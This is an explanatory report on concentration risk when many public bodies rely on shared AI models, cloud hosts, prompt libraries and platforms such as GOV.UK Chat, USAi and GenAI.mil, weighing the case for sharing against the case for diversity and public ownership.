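# Concentration Risk When One AI Component Serves a Whole Public Sector

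## What public bodies share when they use the same AI

Concentration risk is the risk that many organisations will be harmed at once because they rely on the same thing. The term comes from banking, where the textbook case is a lender with too many loans to one borrower or industry. Public bodies now face a similar risk with artificial intelligence, because ministries, councils and armed forces increasingly use the same language models, reach them through the same few cloud companies, and give the models the same written instructions.

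A shared component is a part that many public bodies use in the same form, and a dependent body is one whose work relies on it. An AI assistant is a stack of such parts, and nearly every layer has a different owner. Two departments can buy different assistants from different firms and still rely on the same layer, so a failure in that layer can affect both.

### One question, layer by layer

GOV.UK Chat is a chatbot inside the British government's mobile app. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, built it to answer questions from the guidance on that site. In May 2026 GDS opened it to everyone with the app, which had 563,000 registered users at the time, according to Trendall (2026), in *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*, though each of them has to opt in. The Government Digital Service's *DSIT*, a transparency record of October 2025 filed under the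 initials of the parent department, lists the parts of the pilot version and gives a sample question: "How do I apply for a UTR?" (A UTR is the reference number that the tax office gives a taxpayer.)

The question goes first to the hosting layer, which consists of servers that GDS rents from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The code that steers the question through the system, the database, the search index and the language model all run there. GDS can rewrite its own code, but only Amazon can change or repair the services underneath. The choice of host also narrows the choices in the layers above it. Zach Whitman is chief AI officer at the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys and runs common services for the federal government. In MeriTalk's *GSA Weighs Cost Model for USAi Platform in 2027* (2026), he said that many agencies have access to only one or two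 of the big cloud providers, which limits the models they can use.

Simple pattern-matching then rejects any question that contains a phone number, an email address or a card number. The UTR question contains none, so it reaches the model, which in the pilot was Claude Sonnet 4, made by the US company Anthropic. The model first classifies the question as a greeting, a request for advice, or something that published guidance can answer. The Government Digital Service (GDS) does not train the model. It runs a private instance in its own AWS account, which keeps outsiders away from the data, but the model is the same one that Amazon's other customers use. The pilot ended long ago, but GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) confirmed in March 2026 that Claude models on Amazon's platform power the latest version. US federal agencies can choose Claude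 models too, through a GSA platform called USAi. A fault common to that model family could therefore surface in British and American public services in the same week.

GDS tells the model to ignore what it learned in training and to answer from a knowledge base, a document collection that the system searches for relevant text. Software converts the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looks for passages with similar numbers. To build the collection, GDS starts with more than 700,000 GOV.UK pages, removes document types likely to hold personal data, and splits the remaining pages, about 100,000, into roughly 700,000 passages. Each time someone publishes or updates a page, the website's publishing software sends the new text to the index. The people who write government guidance can therefore change the knowledge base, though most of them have nothing to do with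 the chatbot. Any correction or mistake an official makes on the page on UTRs also reaches the chatbot.

The passages go to the model together with a prompt template, a reusable set of written instructions on the model's role, task and limits. According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the instructions require answers based only on GOV.UK guidance, in GOV.UK style, with citations of the pages used. GDS writes this text and can change it. On USAi, GSA writes the equivalent for the platform's chat tool and has published parts of it in USAi's *API Documentation*. GSA tells the model that it is not an expert in law, health or procurement and should give general guidance only. It also tells the model to redirect requests about "potentially controversial or polarizing topics quickly". This last instruction shapes answers in every agency that uses the chat tool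 as GSA supplies it.

In the pilot, GOV.UK Chat could explain how to apply for a Unique Taxpayer Reference (UTR) but could not look up anyone's tax record. That function could be added with a plugin, an add-on that gives a model instructions, tools or access to data. Many plugins now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to other software. *Using Single Sign-On and MCP to safely connect AI* (Mills and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes how the UK's trade department linked its AI tools to live customer records through an MCP server, a small program that sits between the model and the data. Whoever runs the server controls what the model can access and do through it. If twenty bodies connected their assistants to one server, a single change to that server would alter what all twenty could access.

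As a last step, GOV.UK Chat sends each draft answer through a language model again to check for unsuitable advice, tone or quality, and shows the user only answers that pass, with links to the source pages. During two pilots, people made 508 attempts to trick the system into an inappropriate response, and GDS reports that its safeguards stopped all of them. This is good evidence that the safeguards work against deliberate abuse, but weaker evidence that they catch ordinary mistakes, because the October 2025 record lists only one large language model for sorting, answering and checking. A model may well miss the same errors when checking a draft that it missed when writing it.

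Agencies that share the USAi platform can still have quite different protection at this layer. For models from OpenAI and xAI, GSA switches on Microsoft's standard content filter, which looks for hate, self-harm, sexual and violent content and for attempts to hijack the model's instructions. For models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, GSA adds nothing to the protections those companies provide. An agency that builds its own application on USAi, instead of using the ready-made chat tool, is fully responsible for security and safety.

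### Shared libraries and shared platforms

Prompt templates are the easiest of these layers to share, since they are only text. The UK government's AI Knowledge Hub, a website where public servants pool tools and experience, has a prompt library. In early July 2026 it held 47 entries, 17 of them labelled "Verified". Most concern office work, such as writing a business case, drawing up a risk register or preparing for a meeting with a line report. People in the public or third sector submit prompts by email. According to the site's *About* page, the team reviews every submission and "may" test or edit it, so a prompt can be published without anyone but its author testing it.

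The library also has readers outside Britain. The Australian Public Service Academy, which trains Australia's federal public servants, lists it as a resource suitable for "All staff". The APS Academy's *UK Government Knowledge Hub prompt library* page explains that professionals in the relevant subject have reviewed and approved the verified prompts. It advises caution with the others, which make up most of the library.

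Vindy Hansra, who leads digital work at Croydon Council, found that staff liked training sessions on prompting but went back to working as before, so Croydon gave them finished prompts instead. The successor to that collection is now a pilot for other London boroughs under the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), which the councils use for joint digital projects. Hansra writes in LOTI's *London Prompt & Productivity Library* that it has 66 items, and that users pick the assistant their council runs (Copilot, Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT) to see the content that fits. Some items are closely related to decisions about residents. One card has the assistant audit case notes for inferences presented as observed fact, and a longer guide covers freedom-of-information requests. A flaw in either would matter more than a flaw in a prompt for planning one's week. LOTI plans to maintain the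 library with partner boroughs, according to its *Prompt & Productivity Library pilot*, and the library's licence lets others adapt the material for non-commercial use.

The UK's AI Engineering Lab keeps a public repository for public-sector programmers who use AI coding assistants. The lab's *Software engineers* page lists prompt libraries, code examples, security guardrails and configuration guidance among the repository's contents. Material copied from it can end up in other government systems, where a weak setting would be harder to notice than a clumsy paragraph in a briefing.

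The two large American examples are platforms, which bundle several layers and run them centrally. GSA launched USAi for every federal agency in August 2025, at first free of charge. It offers a chat tool, a programming interface for connecting agencies' own software to the models, and a console for comparing models and tracking use. MeriTalk (2026) reported that more than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026. Bracken (2026) quotes Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's AI architecture, calling it a "shared government platform and landing zone". Agencies do not share all of it. GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi* mentions a dedicated environment for partner agencies, and the choice of models varies by agency. However, GSA alone decides which models the platform carries, and it reserves the right to remove any that fall short of its standards, with notice to users.

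GenAI.mil, the US defence department's platform, is far bigger. In June 2026, six months after launch, the department's Chief Digital and AI Office said over 1.6 million personnel had used it (CDAO, 2026). In September a senior official said 1.7 million of the department's 3 million staff had used it, and about half a million were using AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026). That same week, the department's top AI officer said it had had more than 2 million users in one week, which is inconsistent with a running total of 1.7 million (Graham, 2026). By either figure, more than half the workforce has used a single portal. The Army, Navy, Marines, Air Force and Space Force have all made it their preferred system, and its models (Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT) come from three companies that also supply USAi.

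Knowledge bases are also moving onto the portal. In June the same office began moving the search functions of GAMECHANGER, a tool that holds more than 50,000 defence policy documents, to GenAI.mil. It scheduled the old application to close on the day the replacement entered beta testing, with full service planned for later in the summer.

### A copy and a live service

The libraries differ from the platforms because anyone who takes a prompt from a library, such as the Knowledge Hub, keeps their own copy of the text. This difference matters for nearly everything else about concentration risk. If the Hub's team later corrects a mistake on the page, the copy stays wrong until its owner checks the page again, and the team has no list of owners to warn. But nobody else can break the copy, and its owner still has it if the page disappears.

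Copied prompts also diverge as teams edit them. LOTI's slogan is "copy, paste, tweak", and Defra's *Prompt Library*, from the UK's environment department, tells staff to adapt its examples rather than use them verbatim. After a year, a few dozen teams may each hold a different variant of one prompt. An error in the original will have survived in some variants and vanished from others, which limits the harm but makes the error much harder to find and correct.

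A live service can offer prompts much like those in a library, but users run them inside a central system. Assist, a tool for UK government press and campaign staff, has built-in prompt templates for campaign planning and crisis communications, according to Government Communications' user guide. When its operators change a template, every user gets the new version the next time they open it, whether the change is a correction or a careless mistake.

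Many arrangements fall between a live service and a fixed copy. The GOV.UK Chat record lists a version of Claude dated 14 May 2025. The service was live, since every question went through Amazon's systems, but the model version stayed the same until GDS chose another or the supplier retired it. With a copied prompt, the wording stays the same while the model that processes it changes, and the USAi documentation warns that the same prompt can produce different results on different models. It advises agencies to rerun their tests whenever they change a prompt, a model or a set of source documents. This is sound advice for a team of engineers, but a housing officer who keeps a useful prompt in a notes file has no tests to rerun.

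Experience with models and cloud services therefore applies fairly directly to plugins and knowledge bases that many public bodies call live. It applies only partly to copied prompts, and mainly because the copies still need a live model to run on.

### Four routes of harm and four responses

Harm can reach many dependent bodies together in four ways:

- A common error in a model, prompt template or knowledge base can give many bodies the same wrong answer.
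- An outage at a shared host or service can stop the work of every body that has no other way of doing it.
- A withdrawal of access, by a supplier or by a government with power over the supplier, can take a working service away from everyone it covers.
- Tampering with a shared component can let an attacker reach all its users through one change.

Engineers use the term "single point of failure" for a part whose failure stops everything that relies on it. When several systems fail together for the same reason, they call it a common-cause failure. This can happen even when each public body has a separate installation, if all the installations contain the same flaw.

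There are four main positions on what governments should do about concentration risk. The first is to share one component and check it thoroughly, because most public bodies could never afford checks of that quality alone. The second is to keep several independent components in use, so that no single fault or supplier can affect every public body. The third is public ownership, in which the state owns and controls the components it depends on so that no company or foreign government can take them away. The fourth is a commons, in which public bodies jointly maintain prompts and tools in the open and every user can inspect, correct and copy them.

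## The case for building and checking one component for everyone

People who want public bodies to share one component usually argue first that it would reduce duplication. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025) cites a 2021 count of 44 kinds of user account across British government and 190 separate services for checking what a user has permission to do. The environment department runs four nearly identical services for trade in agricultural food because the policy requirements behind them differ slightly. A second body that adopts an existing component avoids most of the cost of building it.

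The same reasoning applies to checking, where the fixed costs are high. Suppose, using invented figures, that 300 councils use a plugin and a thorough security test of it costs £60,000. Few councils could justify that alone. If each spent £1,000 on a quick look instead, they would spend £300,000 between them and still have no thorough test. If they pooled their money, they could have one for £200 each. The saving covers only what is the same everywhere, such as the plugin's code. Each housing office would still have to find out whether the plugin suits it.

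Pooling also makes better use of scarce specialists. According to the review, half of the government's digital recruitment campaigns failed in 2024, and digital and data staff make up 2% of the local government workforce, against a benchmark of 4%. A central team can serve councils that could not hire their own specialists. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A blueprint for modern digital government* (2025), ministers promised a service to test AI models and products before release, and another to scan the public sector for security weaknesses. GDS had already tested Microsoft's Copilot assistant in late 2024 with 20,000 staff from 12 organisations, according to the UK government's *Artificial intelligence resources for the public sector*. Twelve separate trials would have repeated the same work with smaller samples.

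Senators Ted Cruz, Gary Peters and Ron Wyden made the security argument in January 2024, when they introduced the US Senate's *Source code Harmonization And Reuse in Information Technology Act* (2024), known as the SHARE IT Act. They argued that when agencies write similar software separately, one agency can introduce a weakness that the others never hear about, whereas shared code would benefit from "collective security auditing and updates". They offered no measurements to support this, and the final law omits the passage.

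A correction to a live shared service also reaches everyone at once. GOV.UK Pay, which lets public bodies take card payments, is now moving its users in local authorities, police forces and the armed forces to a new card provider, Adyen. GDS manages the change centrally, so hundreds of bodies don't each have to find a provider, though they will all depend on Adyen. Prompts copied from a library don't get central corrections.

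Supporters also appeal to fairness. The blueprint calls for "high standards for everyone, everywhere". If two councils' assistants search different document collections, residents in the same circumstances can get different answers about the same national rule. A shared knowledge base removes that source of difference. The argument is good for income tax but weaker for housing allocation or bin collections, where councils deliberately have different rules.

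One large buyer can also ask for a better deal than hundreds of small ones. Each of the 209 hospital bodies in the NHS negotiates and buys its own infrastructure, the review found, and more than 320 councils negotiate their own agreements. In the United States, the General Services Administration (GSA, 2026) complains that federal agencies often buy identical items at different prices. However, a joint deal does not oblige agencies to use the same product. GSA has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others, so two agencies can pay the group price and still run different models.

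### From government as a platform to AI policy

Tim O'Reilly, an American technology publisher, popularised the phrase "government as a platform" around 2010. He mainly meant a government that opens its data and systems for outsiders to build on, but in Britain the phrase came to mean common components that departments plug into their own services. GDS began with the GOV.UK website, which replaced 1,882 separate sites within three years, then built Pay and Notify, a service for sending texts, emails and letters. By 2017 it planned to spend 57% of its budget over four years developing platforms, according to the National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2017).

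Official AI policy has adopted this idea almost unchanged. In its *Artificial Intelligence Playbook*, the UK government (2025) tells departments to "reuse ideas, code and infrastructure" from others with similar problems, and to consider who else in the public sector could use what they build. Departments can ignore this guidance. In the US, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, requires agencies to share their custom AI code with each other, including models and model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). Agencies can refuse where the law or a contract forbids sharing, or where sharing would endanger security, privacy or their own operations. The memo also tells them to reuse each other's assessments of how well AI systems perform, which makes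 the "check once" argument official policy. The policy has support in both parties. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* traces the provisions on sharing and reuse to a memo from the Biden administration.

### What the SHARE IT Act covers and leaves out

The US Congress' *SHARE IT Act*, which became law on 23 December 2024, covers code that federal employees write as part of their job and code that contractors write at the government's expense. Agencies must keep this code, with its documentation and build files, in a public or private repository that staff of other agencies can access. They must also publish a description so that others can find it. New contracts for custom software must give the whole government the right to use and modify the software. The duties apply only to code that agencies write or revise from mid-2025, and Congress provided no extra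 money.

The law excludes commercial software and the scripts that configure it. It therefore does not cover the commercial language model, the cloud services the model runs on or any plugin that an agency buys ready-made, which together make up most of an AI assistant. Christopher Steven Marcum, who helped write federal guidance on buying AI, notes in FedScoop's *Closed-source software makes for a bad government IT outlook* (2026) that agencies typically license their email, calendars and collaboration tools as commercial cloud services too. The law therefore did not cover the Microsoft systems that failed on 12 November 2026. The bill's sponsor in the House of Representatives put federal spending on software development at about $6 billion a year, only part of it for custom code, according to MeriTalk's *House passes bill pushing agencies to share custom code*. Agencies spend more than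 eighty times as much on common goods and services, a category that includes commercial IT.

Shared prompts do not fit the law's definitions well either, but for a different reason. The law defines source code as commands "written in a computer programming language" that a computer can execute. A prompt template in plain English probably does not meet that definition, though an agency's own plugin clearly does, and the definition of custom code mentions plugins by name. An agency might have to share a prompt template that came bundled with custom software, as part of the documentation or the files needed to run it. The law would not cover a prompt that an official writes for a commercial chatbot, or the documents in a knowledge base, although it does cover the data models and schemas that go with custom code. Agencies can still share all these things voluntarily.

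It is too early to say how much reuse the law has produced. The law requires agencies to report how often others reuse their code and whether anyone maintains it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, has until 23 December 2026 to assess how agencies have carried out the law. The compliance guide from HHS, the US health department, mostly covers how to attach a standard description file to each repository. These files make code easier to find, which is necessary for reuse but doesn't guarantee it.

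### What sharing has saved

The best British shared components are widely reused. More than 600 organisations take payments through GOV.UK Pay, for almost 1,800 services, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Pay at 10* (2026). The organisations include 157 local authorities, 41% of the UK total. GOV.UK Pay's own *Performance data* (2026) also lists several air cadet squadrons with one service each. Before Pay, every organisation had to find its own card provider and do its own compliance work, which a cadet squadron would probably not have attempted. Notify had sent 12 billion messages by February 2026, and more than 11,000 services used it, according to the Government Digital Service's *More than a helpdesk* (2026).

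These counts come from the services' own records and measure take-up. The anniversary account of Pay mentions "considerable cost" under the old arrangements but gives no figure for money saved. The figure for Notify is a forecast from 2019, when ministers expected it to save £175 million over five years, according to the UK government's *Government's streamlined messaging service to save taxpayer £175m*. Part of that saving was to come from people no longer needing to phone call centres, which any good messaging system would achieve, whether or not services shared it.

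British governments have tried since 2004 to cut costs by having departments share back-office systems for payroll, finance and personnel. By 2016, two shared service centres had saved £90 million on an investment of £94 million, according to National Audit Office (NAO) findings reported by ChannelBiz (2016). The standard platform that departments had moved to was out of date by the time it came online.

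The current programme groups departments into five clusters, each with its own system. The National Audit Office's *Update on government shared services* (2026) puts the expected net benefits at £1.0 billion over the programme's lifetime. That is also a projection, but government has already spent £459 million since 2020. The auditors found no clear owner with the power to make departments join. They also found that some clusters did not want a central recruitment platform because their new systems could already handle recruitment. The Cabinet Office cut the platform back in October 2025 and estimated the cost of the reset at £26 million to £38 million.

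Payroll is harder to share than a prompt because departments had to change their procedures and data to fit the common system, whereas an official can try a shared prompt in a minute and drop it. The NAO's findings apply more closely to AI platforms and plugins that connect to case records than to prompts, because these platforms and plugins need the same slow work on data and procedures. In either case, the savings depend on people using the component, and a central team that builds it before asking users what they need can end up paying for it twice.

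Reported savings from joint buying are much larger in the United States. The budget office says the government has saved more than $111 billion since 2014 by buying common goods "like a single enterprise", as GAO's *Government Contracting* (2025) reports. The auditors did not recalculate this number, and they add that data problems have held the effort back for years. For technology alone, the General Services Administration's *OneGov Saves Taxpayers $1.1 Billion in First Year* attributes the savings to 20 agreements with large suppliers. When the total stood at $800 million, GSA officials described it as largely "cost avoidance", according to MeriTalk's *GSA says OneGov is saving hundreds of millions*. That normally means the gap between what agencies paid and an estimate of what they would have paid, so the total depends on the accuracy of the estimate. Some agencies got AI tools for less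 than a dollar, which looks like an offer to win customers and is poor evidence of what the tools will cost once agencies depend on them.

None of these figures measures a shared prompt, plugin or knowledge base. The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026) estimates that AI could save the civil service £6.3 billion a year. GDS calculated that figure by having a language model score the tasks in 200,000 job descriptions, and it covers any use of AI, whether or not departments share it. Better figures may take time because departments do not understand what their services cost, as the NAO has warned, according to PublicTechnology's *Great services drive had limited progress, NAO report finds* (2025), and nobody can measure a saving without knowing the original cost.

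### Yearly savings and rare failures

Someone could accept all these benefits and still think that governments will share too much. Savings show up in every annual budget, while a failure that hits everyone may come once in a generation. Suppose that sharing a component saves £5 million a year but carries a 2% yearly chance of a joint failure costing £400 million. The expected loss is £8 million a year, so sharing is a bad bargain. Yet the chance of getting through ten years without such a failure is about 80%, and by then the officials who chose to share would have £50 million of savings to their credit. (The numbers are again invented, and real estimates of joint failure are much harder to make.)

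British practice gives this objection some support. The benefits framework advises officials to model a best, a middle and a worst case, but its examples of what to vary are how many people take up the service and how much time it saves. They do not include a shared system failing for all its users at once, although the Treasury's general appraisal rules still apply. The digital government review found "little reward" for leaders who prioritise reliability or reducing risk. All the organisations that answered its survey used one of two leading cloud providers. The review calls this a concentration risk, which central government had only begun to track.

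Supporters of sharing reply that separate systems fail too, mostly unnoticed. Their best evidence comes from the same review, which found that a quarter of the organisations surveyed had critical outages in 2024. In October that year, NHS bodies in Northamptonshire and Leicestershire had a major network incident every week. Nobody records the size and effects of such incidents centrally. The review lists five that made the news, and most were failures of national systems, such as airport passport gates and the emergency call service. Weekly incidents in two counties get far less attention, though over a year they may harm patients there as much as a national failure would.

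Many small failures can add up to a large one, so a comparison that counts only joint failures is unfair to sharing. But this does not show that sharing would reduce the total. Many of the failing systems are old and underfunded, and a public body could replace its system with a modern one that it does not share. Small failures are also easier to manage in one respect, because a hospital whose network is down can send patients to a neighbouring hospital whose network is working.

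The case for a shared component is most persuasive for small bodies and for errors that don't interrupt the service. An outage is obvious, but a district council with an out-of-date prompt could give residents wrong advice for months, because it has no specialist to test the answers and receives too few complaints to show a pattern. A central team running the same prompt for 200 councils would see many more complaints, provided that the councils passed them on.

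## The case for keeping several independent components

If 200 councils share a prompt that contains a mistake, all 200 give the wrong advice until a central team spots it. People who favour several components think governments underrate that exposure. Their best-known text is *CyberInsecurity*, a paper about operating systems that Dan Geer, then chief technology officer of the consulting company @Stake, and other security specialists published in September 2003. They wrote that most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating systems, so most were open to the same viruses and worms at the same time. They thought the only way to stop this was "to avoid monoculture", a state in which all or most users in a field rely on the same or very similar systems.

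Geer lost his job after the report came out, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). He felt vindicated in March 2006, when Microsoft announced that it would add "code-scrambling diversity" to Windows Vista. This technique arranges the same program differently in each computer's memory, so an attack that works on one machine often fails on the next. Buyers get some of the protection of diversity while still sharing one product. But scrambling only hinders attacks that depend on how the code is arranged. A prompt template that contains last year's income limit for a benefit will produce wrong answers however it is arranged.

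Splitting councils between independent assistants makes it less likely that all of them suffer a failure in the same year, but it does not reduce the average number affected. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 300 councils use one assistant with a 2% chance of a serious failure each year. If half of them switch to a second assistant that has the same 2% chance and fails independently, failures still affect six councils a year on average, and the chance of at least one failure nearly doubles, to about 4%. However, the chance of all 300 suffering a failure in the same year falls from one in 50 to one in 2,500. The split is therefore worthwhile only if a failure at 300 councils does more than twice as much harm as a failure at 150. It may well do, since councils with working systems can take calls for the others or lend them staff.

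Giving every council both assistants costs more, but a council then loses its service only if both fail at the same time, provided that staff notice when one fails and switch to the other. Staff would notice an outage within minutes, but they might not notice wrong answers for months.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from over 100 experts, applies the concern to AI. A small number of models, mostly from the US and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it. Testing a model thoroughly before release is hard because regulators and even developers struggle to track all its uses, and repairing it after release disrupts the people using it.

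In the review, which makes no policy recommendations, Bengio and colleagues warn that separately developed models may share weaknesses because they seem to process information in similar ways. If so, a second model would give less protection than the arithmetic above suggests. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), found little research on how to predict or mitigate single points of failure in AI, so there is not much direct evidence on how well any remedy works.

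### Two exercises with a compromised supplier

Some of the evidence on governments comes from tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented crisis. In February 2025 the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, ran one on IT concentration in the Australian government. It worked with the law firm Gilbert + Tobin and the Tech Council of Australia, an industry body. The organisers' summary lists no funder. This matters because technology companies stand to gain or lose business if governments change how they buy.

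In the exercise, a red team played the attackers and a blue team the defenders. The organisers concluded that when attackers compromise a single provider's tools, failures can cascade through connected government systems, responses slow down and officials have few alternatives. They called concentration risk "a tangible challenge" and urged Australia to address it in its rules on security, investment and procurement. Under the country's Information Security Manual, organisations are already supposed to look for several potential suppliers for critical applications, but the organisers wanted the manual to have buyers also assess how much they depend on any one supplier.

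The same group had run an American version on 11 April 2024, which its coordinator, Ari Schwartz, described to Federal News Network. Two teams played fictional federal agencies, one of which relied much more heavily than the other on an invented supplier called OmniCorp. A third team played the executive branch, and a fourth played attackers working for China. The attackers began with stolen signing keys for OmniCorp's identity system, the software that decides who may log in to all its products. The teams took turns, and the attackers moved quickly through the agency that used more OmniCorp technology and did serious damage. The agency with more varied technology suffered much less.

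That result depends heavily on the starting position. Attackers who hold the keys to one supplier's products will do more harm where there are more of those products. If they had started with a flaw in one of the varied agency's smaller suppliers, that agency might have fared worse, and an agency with many suppliers has more places where such a flaw could exist. The exercise plausibly shows how far damage can spread once attackers control a common layer. It cannot show how often attackers gain that control, or whether one supplier with a large security budget is breached less often than five smaller ones. Schwartz mentions that defenders of a single supplier like to compare it to gold reserves, which they say are easier to guard when they are all in Fort Knox.

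Schwartz, Banghart and McGiff, who wrote up the American exercise, acknowledge that it raised "a host of questions that the scenario was not designed to answer". One difficulty is that there is no agreed way to measure concentration. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Risks Associated with IT Monoculture Needs Further Examination* describes the usual approach as knowing it when one sees it. The Center was still asking for a common definition and a metric a year later, when it held another exercise with officials from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

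These exercises apply best to plugins and hosting services. An MCP server that connects twenty bodies to their case records holds credentials much like OmniCorp's keys, so an attacker who took it over could reach all twenty. The exercises barely apply to copied prompts, which give an attacker no access.

### When there is no second office to ask

Diversity also has a moral defence. Suppose a landlord's screening software rejects a reliable tenant because of a quirk in its training data. The tenant can try the next landlord, but if every landlord in the city uses the same software, the same quirk shuts the tenant out everywhere. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman call this "systemic exclusion". *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar, Creel and colleagues, 2023) summarises the point that such exclusion is unfair to the people it affects even if the software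 is highly accurate overall.

A private landlord or employer that chooses badly mostly harms itself, and a person it turns away for a silly reason may have no moral complaint. But losing access to a whole area of life is a grave harm that needs a justification, and a quirk in the data cannot provide one. Making decisions less uniform therefore matters more than finding every quirk. One way is to keep several equally accurate models and pick one at random for each applicant.

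Jain and colleagues describe such decision points as bottlenecks, following the legal theorist Joseph Fishkin. A bottleneck is more severe when it affects more people and opportunities or comes closer to an absolute bar. Jain and colleagues want to open more paths around severe bottlenecks, even where the test is legitimate.

Public-sector hiring fits this argument well. In 2023, eight of the ten largest US federal agencies reportedly used the same résumé-screening service, so an applicant whose résumé it misread could have met the same obstacle at several agencies. But sharing a service does not prove that this happened, because each agency may have set its own criteria and had staff read the rejected applications.

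For most public services, people can apply to only one office. Only the tax office can issue a Unique Taxpayer Reference, and someone who is refused a disability benefit cannot apply to a rival benefits agency. Giving different offices different software does not help these people. Their second chance is a review or an appeal, so it is more useful to keep components independent across the stages of a single case. If the same model summarises the file for the official who refuses a claim and for the official who reviews the refusal, both summaries may leave out the same doctor's letter. A review that uses a different model, or none, is more independent of the first decision.

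The argument also applies across services that have no competitors. If the tax office, the benefits agency and the housing department all use the same plugin to read identity documents, a person whose papers it misreads could have trouble with all three.

Random selection among models is reasonable for a job shortlist, where more people are qualified than the employer can interview, but it is much harder to defend for entitlements. A benefit claimant who meets the legal conditions is entitled to the money, and two claimants with the same facts should get the same answer. For entitlements, a second model is more useful as a check. Officials can give both models the same cases and look closely at those where the answers differ.

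### Apparent and real diversity

Two components protect against a failure only if that failure would not affect both. Different contracts and brand names are a poor guide to this, because components that look separate often share a layer.

| What a government has | What the two still share | A failure that would reach both |
|---|---|---|
| Two products built on one model | The model | The model misreads a common type of medical letter |
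| Two models on one cloud | The host | The cloud company's login system goes down |
| Two models given one prompt template | The instructions | The template contains last year's income limit |
| Two models searching one knowledge base | The documents | An official publishes the wrong deadline |

On GenAI.mil, the US military's portal, a fault in Grok need not affect someone who uses Gemini, but an outage of the portal would cut staff off from every model. Similarly, a London council that switches assistants but keeps using the same prompts from LOTI's library also keeps any mistakes in them.

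Different AI systems can also depend on the same hardware. In *AI in Government*, a blog post on AI monoculture, prue (2025) points out that the great majority of advanced AI work ran on chips from one company, Nvidia. A flaw in those chips' built-in software could disrupt competing models, even on competing clouds.

Whether two components are independent depends on the type of failure. From the 1960s to the 1980s, prue recounts, the US Department of Defense insisted that at least two plants be able to make its critical electronic components. Such a rule protects against a fire at one plant, but not against a design mistake if both plants make the same chip. Similarly, running one model on two clouds helps with an outage at one of the cloud companies, but the model's wrong answers are still wrong on both.

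A buyer who wants real diversity has to ask each supplier which model, host and document collection its product relies on, and ask again whenever the supplier changes any of them. Two departments that buy separately may never compare the answers.

### What a second component costs

Every extra component needs testing, security work and staff who understand it. In the earlier invented example, a second plugin would need its own thorough test, which would raise each council's bill from £200 to £400. Most councils could afford that, but the ongoing work is a bigger burden. Someone has to adjust each prompt for both models and repeat the tests after every change. Specialists are scarce, and two half-checked components can be worse than one checked properly by a good team. Each new supplier also gives attackers another way in.

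A government that spreads its spending may also get smaller discounts. Australia negotiates central deals with six technology suppliers, including AWS and Microsoft, and iTnews' *DTA cuts government's biggest tech buyers out of vendor talks* put the estimated "cost avoidance" at A$1.6 billion over five years. This estimate has the same weakness as the American ones. According to an outside review reported by iTnews, the large agencies that use the deals had no part in the negotiations, and the discounts were underwhelming.

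Dependence can also push prices up over time, because a supplier has less reason to offer a good price to a customer that cannot leave. *Learnings Australia can take from other jurisdictions*, a chapter of the same review published by the Digital Transformation Agency, describes a constant tension between consistency, dependency and competition, with "no one permanent solution". It cites Canada and New Zealand as good examples of governments that keep their bargaining power by not relying too much on single sellers.

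The usual reply to the cost objection is that only critical functions need a second component. prue proposes the strictest diversity requirements for national security, the courts and essential infrastructure, with lighter rules elsewhere. On this view, a prompt for preparing a meeting needs no backup, because an official can write the agenda, but a system that helps pay benefits does. The second component can also be smaller than the first. A benefits agency might keep a simpler system that handles only urgent payments, and have staff use it for a day every few months so they remember how.

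This would cut the cost greatly, but it works badly if each body decides for itself what is critical. Any hospital would give a plugin that writes appointment letters a low ranking. If 150 hospitals used the same plugin and an update made it print the wrong dates, patients across the country would miss their appointments, though no single hospital had a good reason to pay for an alternative. After the Australian exercise, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law recommended that every federal body assess its concentration risks and report them to the Department of Home Affairs. The department could then notice when many bodies have a minor dependency on the same component, as long as the reports name the component and not just the company that sold it.

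## The case for public ownership and control

A second supplier gives little protection if one government can cut off both. Suppose, with invented figures, that every council has three AI assistants from three American companies, and that each assistant has a 2% chance of a serious failure in any year. If they fail independently, the chance of losing all three in the same year is one in 125,000. If there is also a 1% chance that the US government restricts exports of all three, the chance of losing them all rises to about one in 100, and adding a fourth American supplier would not lower it.

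People who favour public ownership conclude that who controls a component matters more than how many bodies share it. In their view, 300 councils can safely use one assistant if public staff run it on machines no outsider can switch off, can examine and test how it works, and have the right to keep using and changing it after any contract ends. Westminster Brief's *technology sovereignty* records that an MP in a Commons debate in March 2026 defined sovereign technology as something a foreign power could not switch off. Three months later the US government temporarily barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, and the idea gained many more supporters.

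Mike Bracken, who founded the Government Digital Service, thinks institutions usually give up control without any such crisis, "one reasonable decision at a time" (Koopman, 2026, *GOV.UK founder warns Britain is 'dangerously dependent' on foreign AI*). Renewing a contract is often cheaper this year than moving to another system, but each renewal leaves more data to move and more staff habits to change if the institution switches later.

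### Spending on American cloud companies

The dependence is widest in cloud services. The Next Web's *Britain's public sector runs on US cloud* (2026), citing an analysis by the trade magazine Computer Weekly, reports that 95% of central and local public bodies paid for services from the big US cloud companies in 2023/24. The share rises to 99% of more than 1,100 organisations when software running on those companies' platforms is included. Public bodies spent £17.7 billion with major technology suppliers, including £9.9 billion with the cloud companies or their resellers. The Ministry of Defence spent the most (£1.09 billion), followed by HM Revenue & Customs, the tax office (£1.01 billion).

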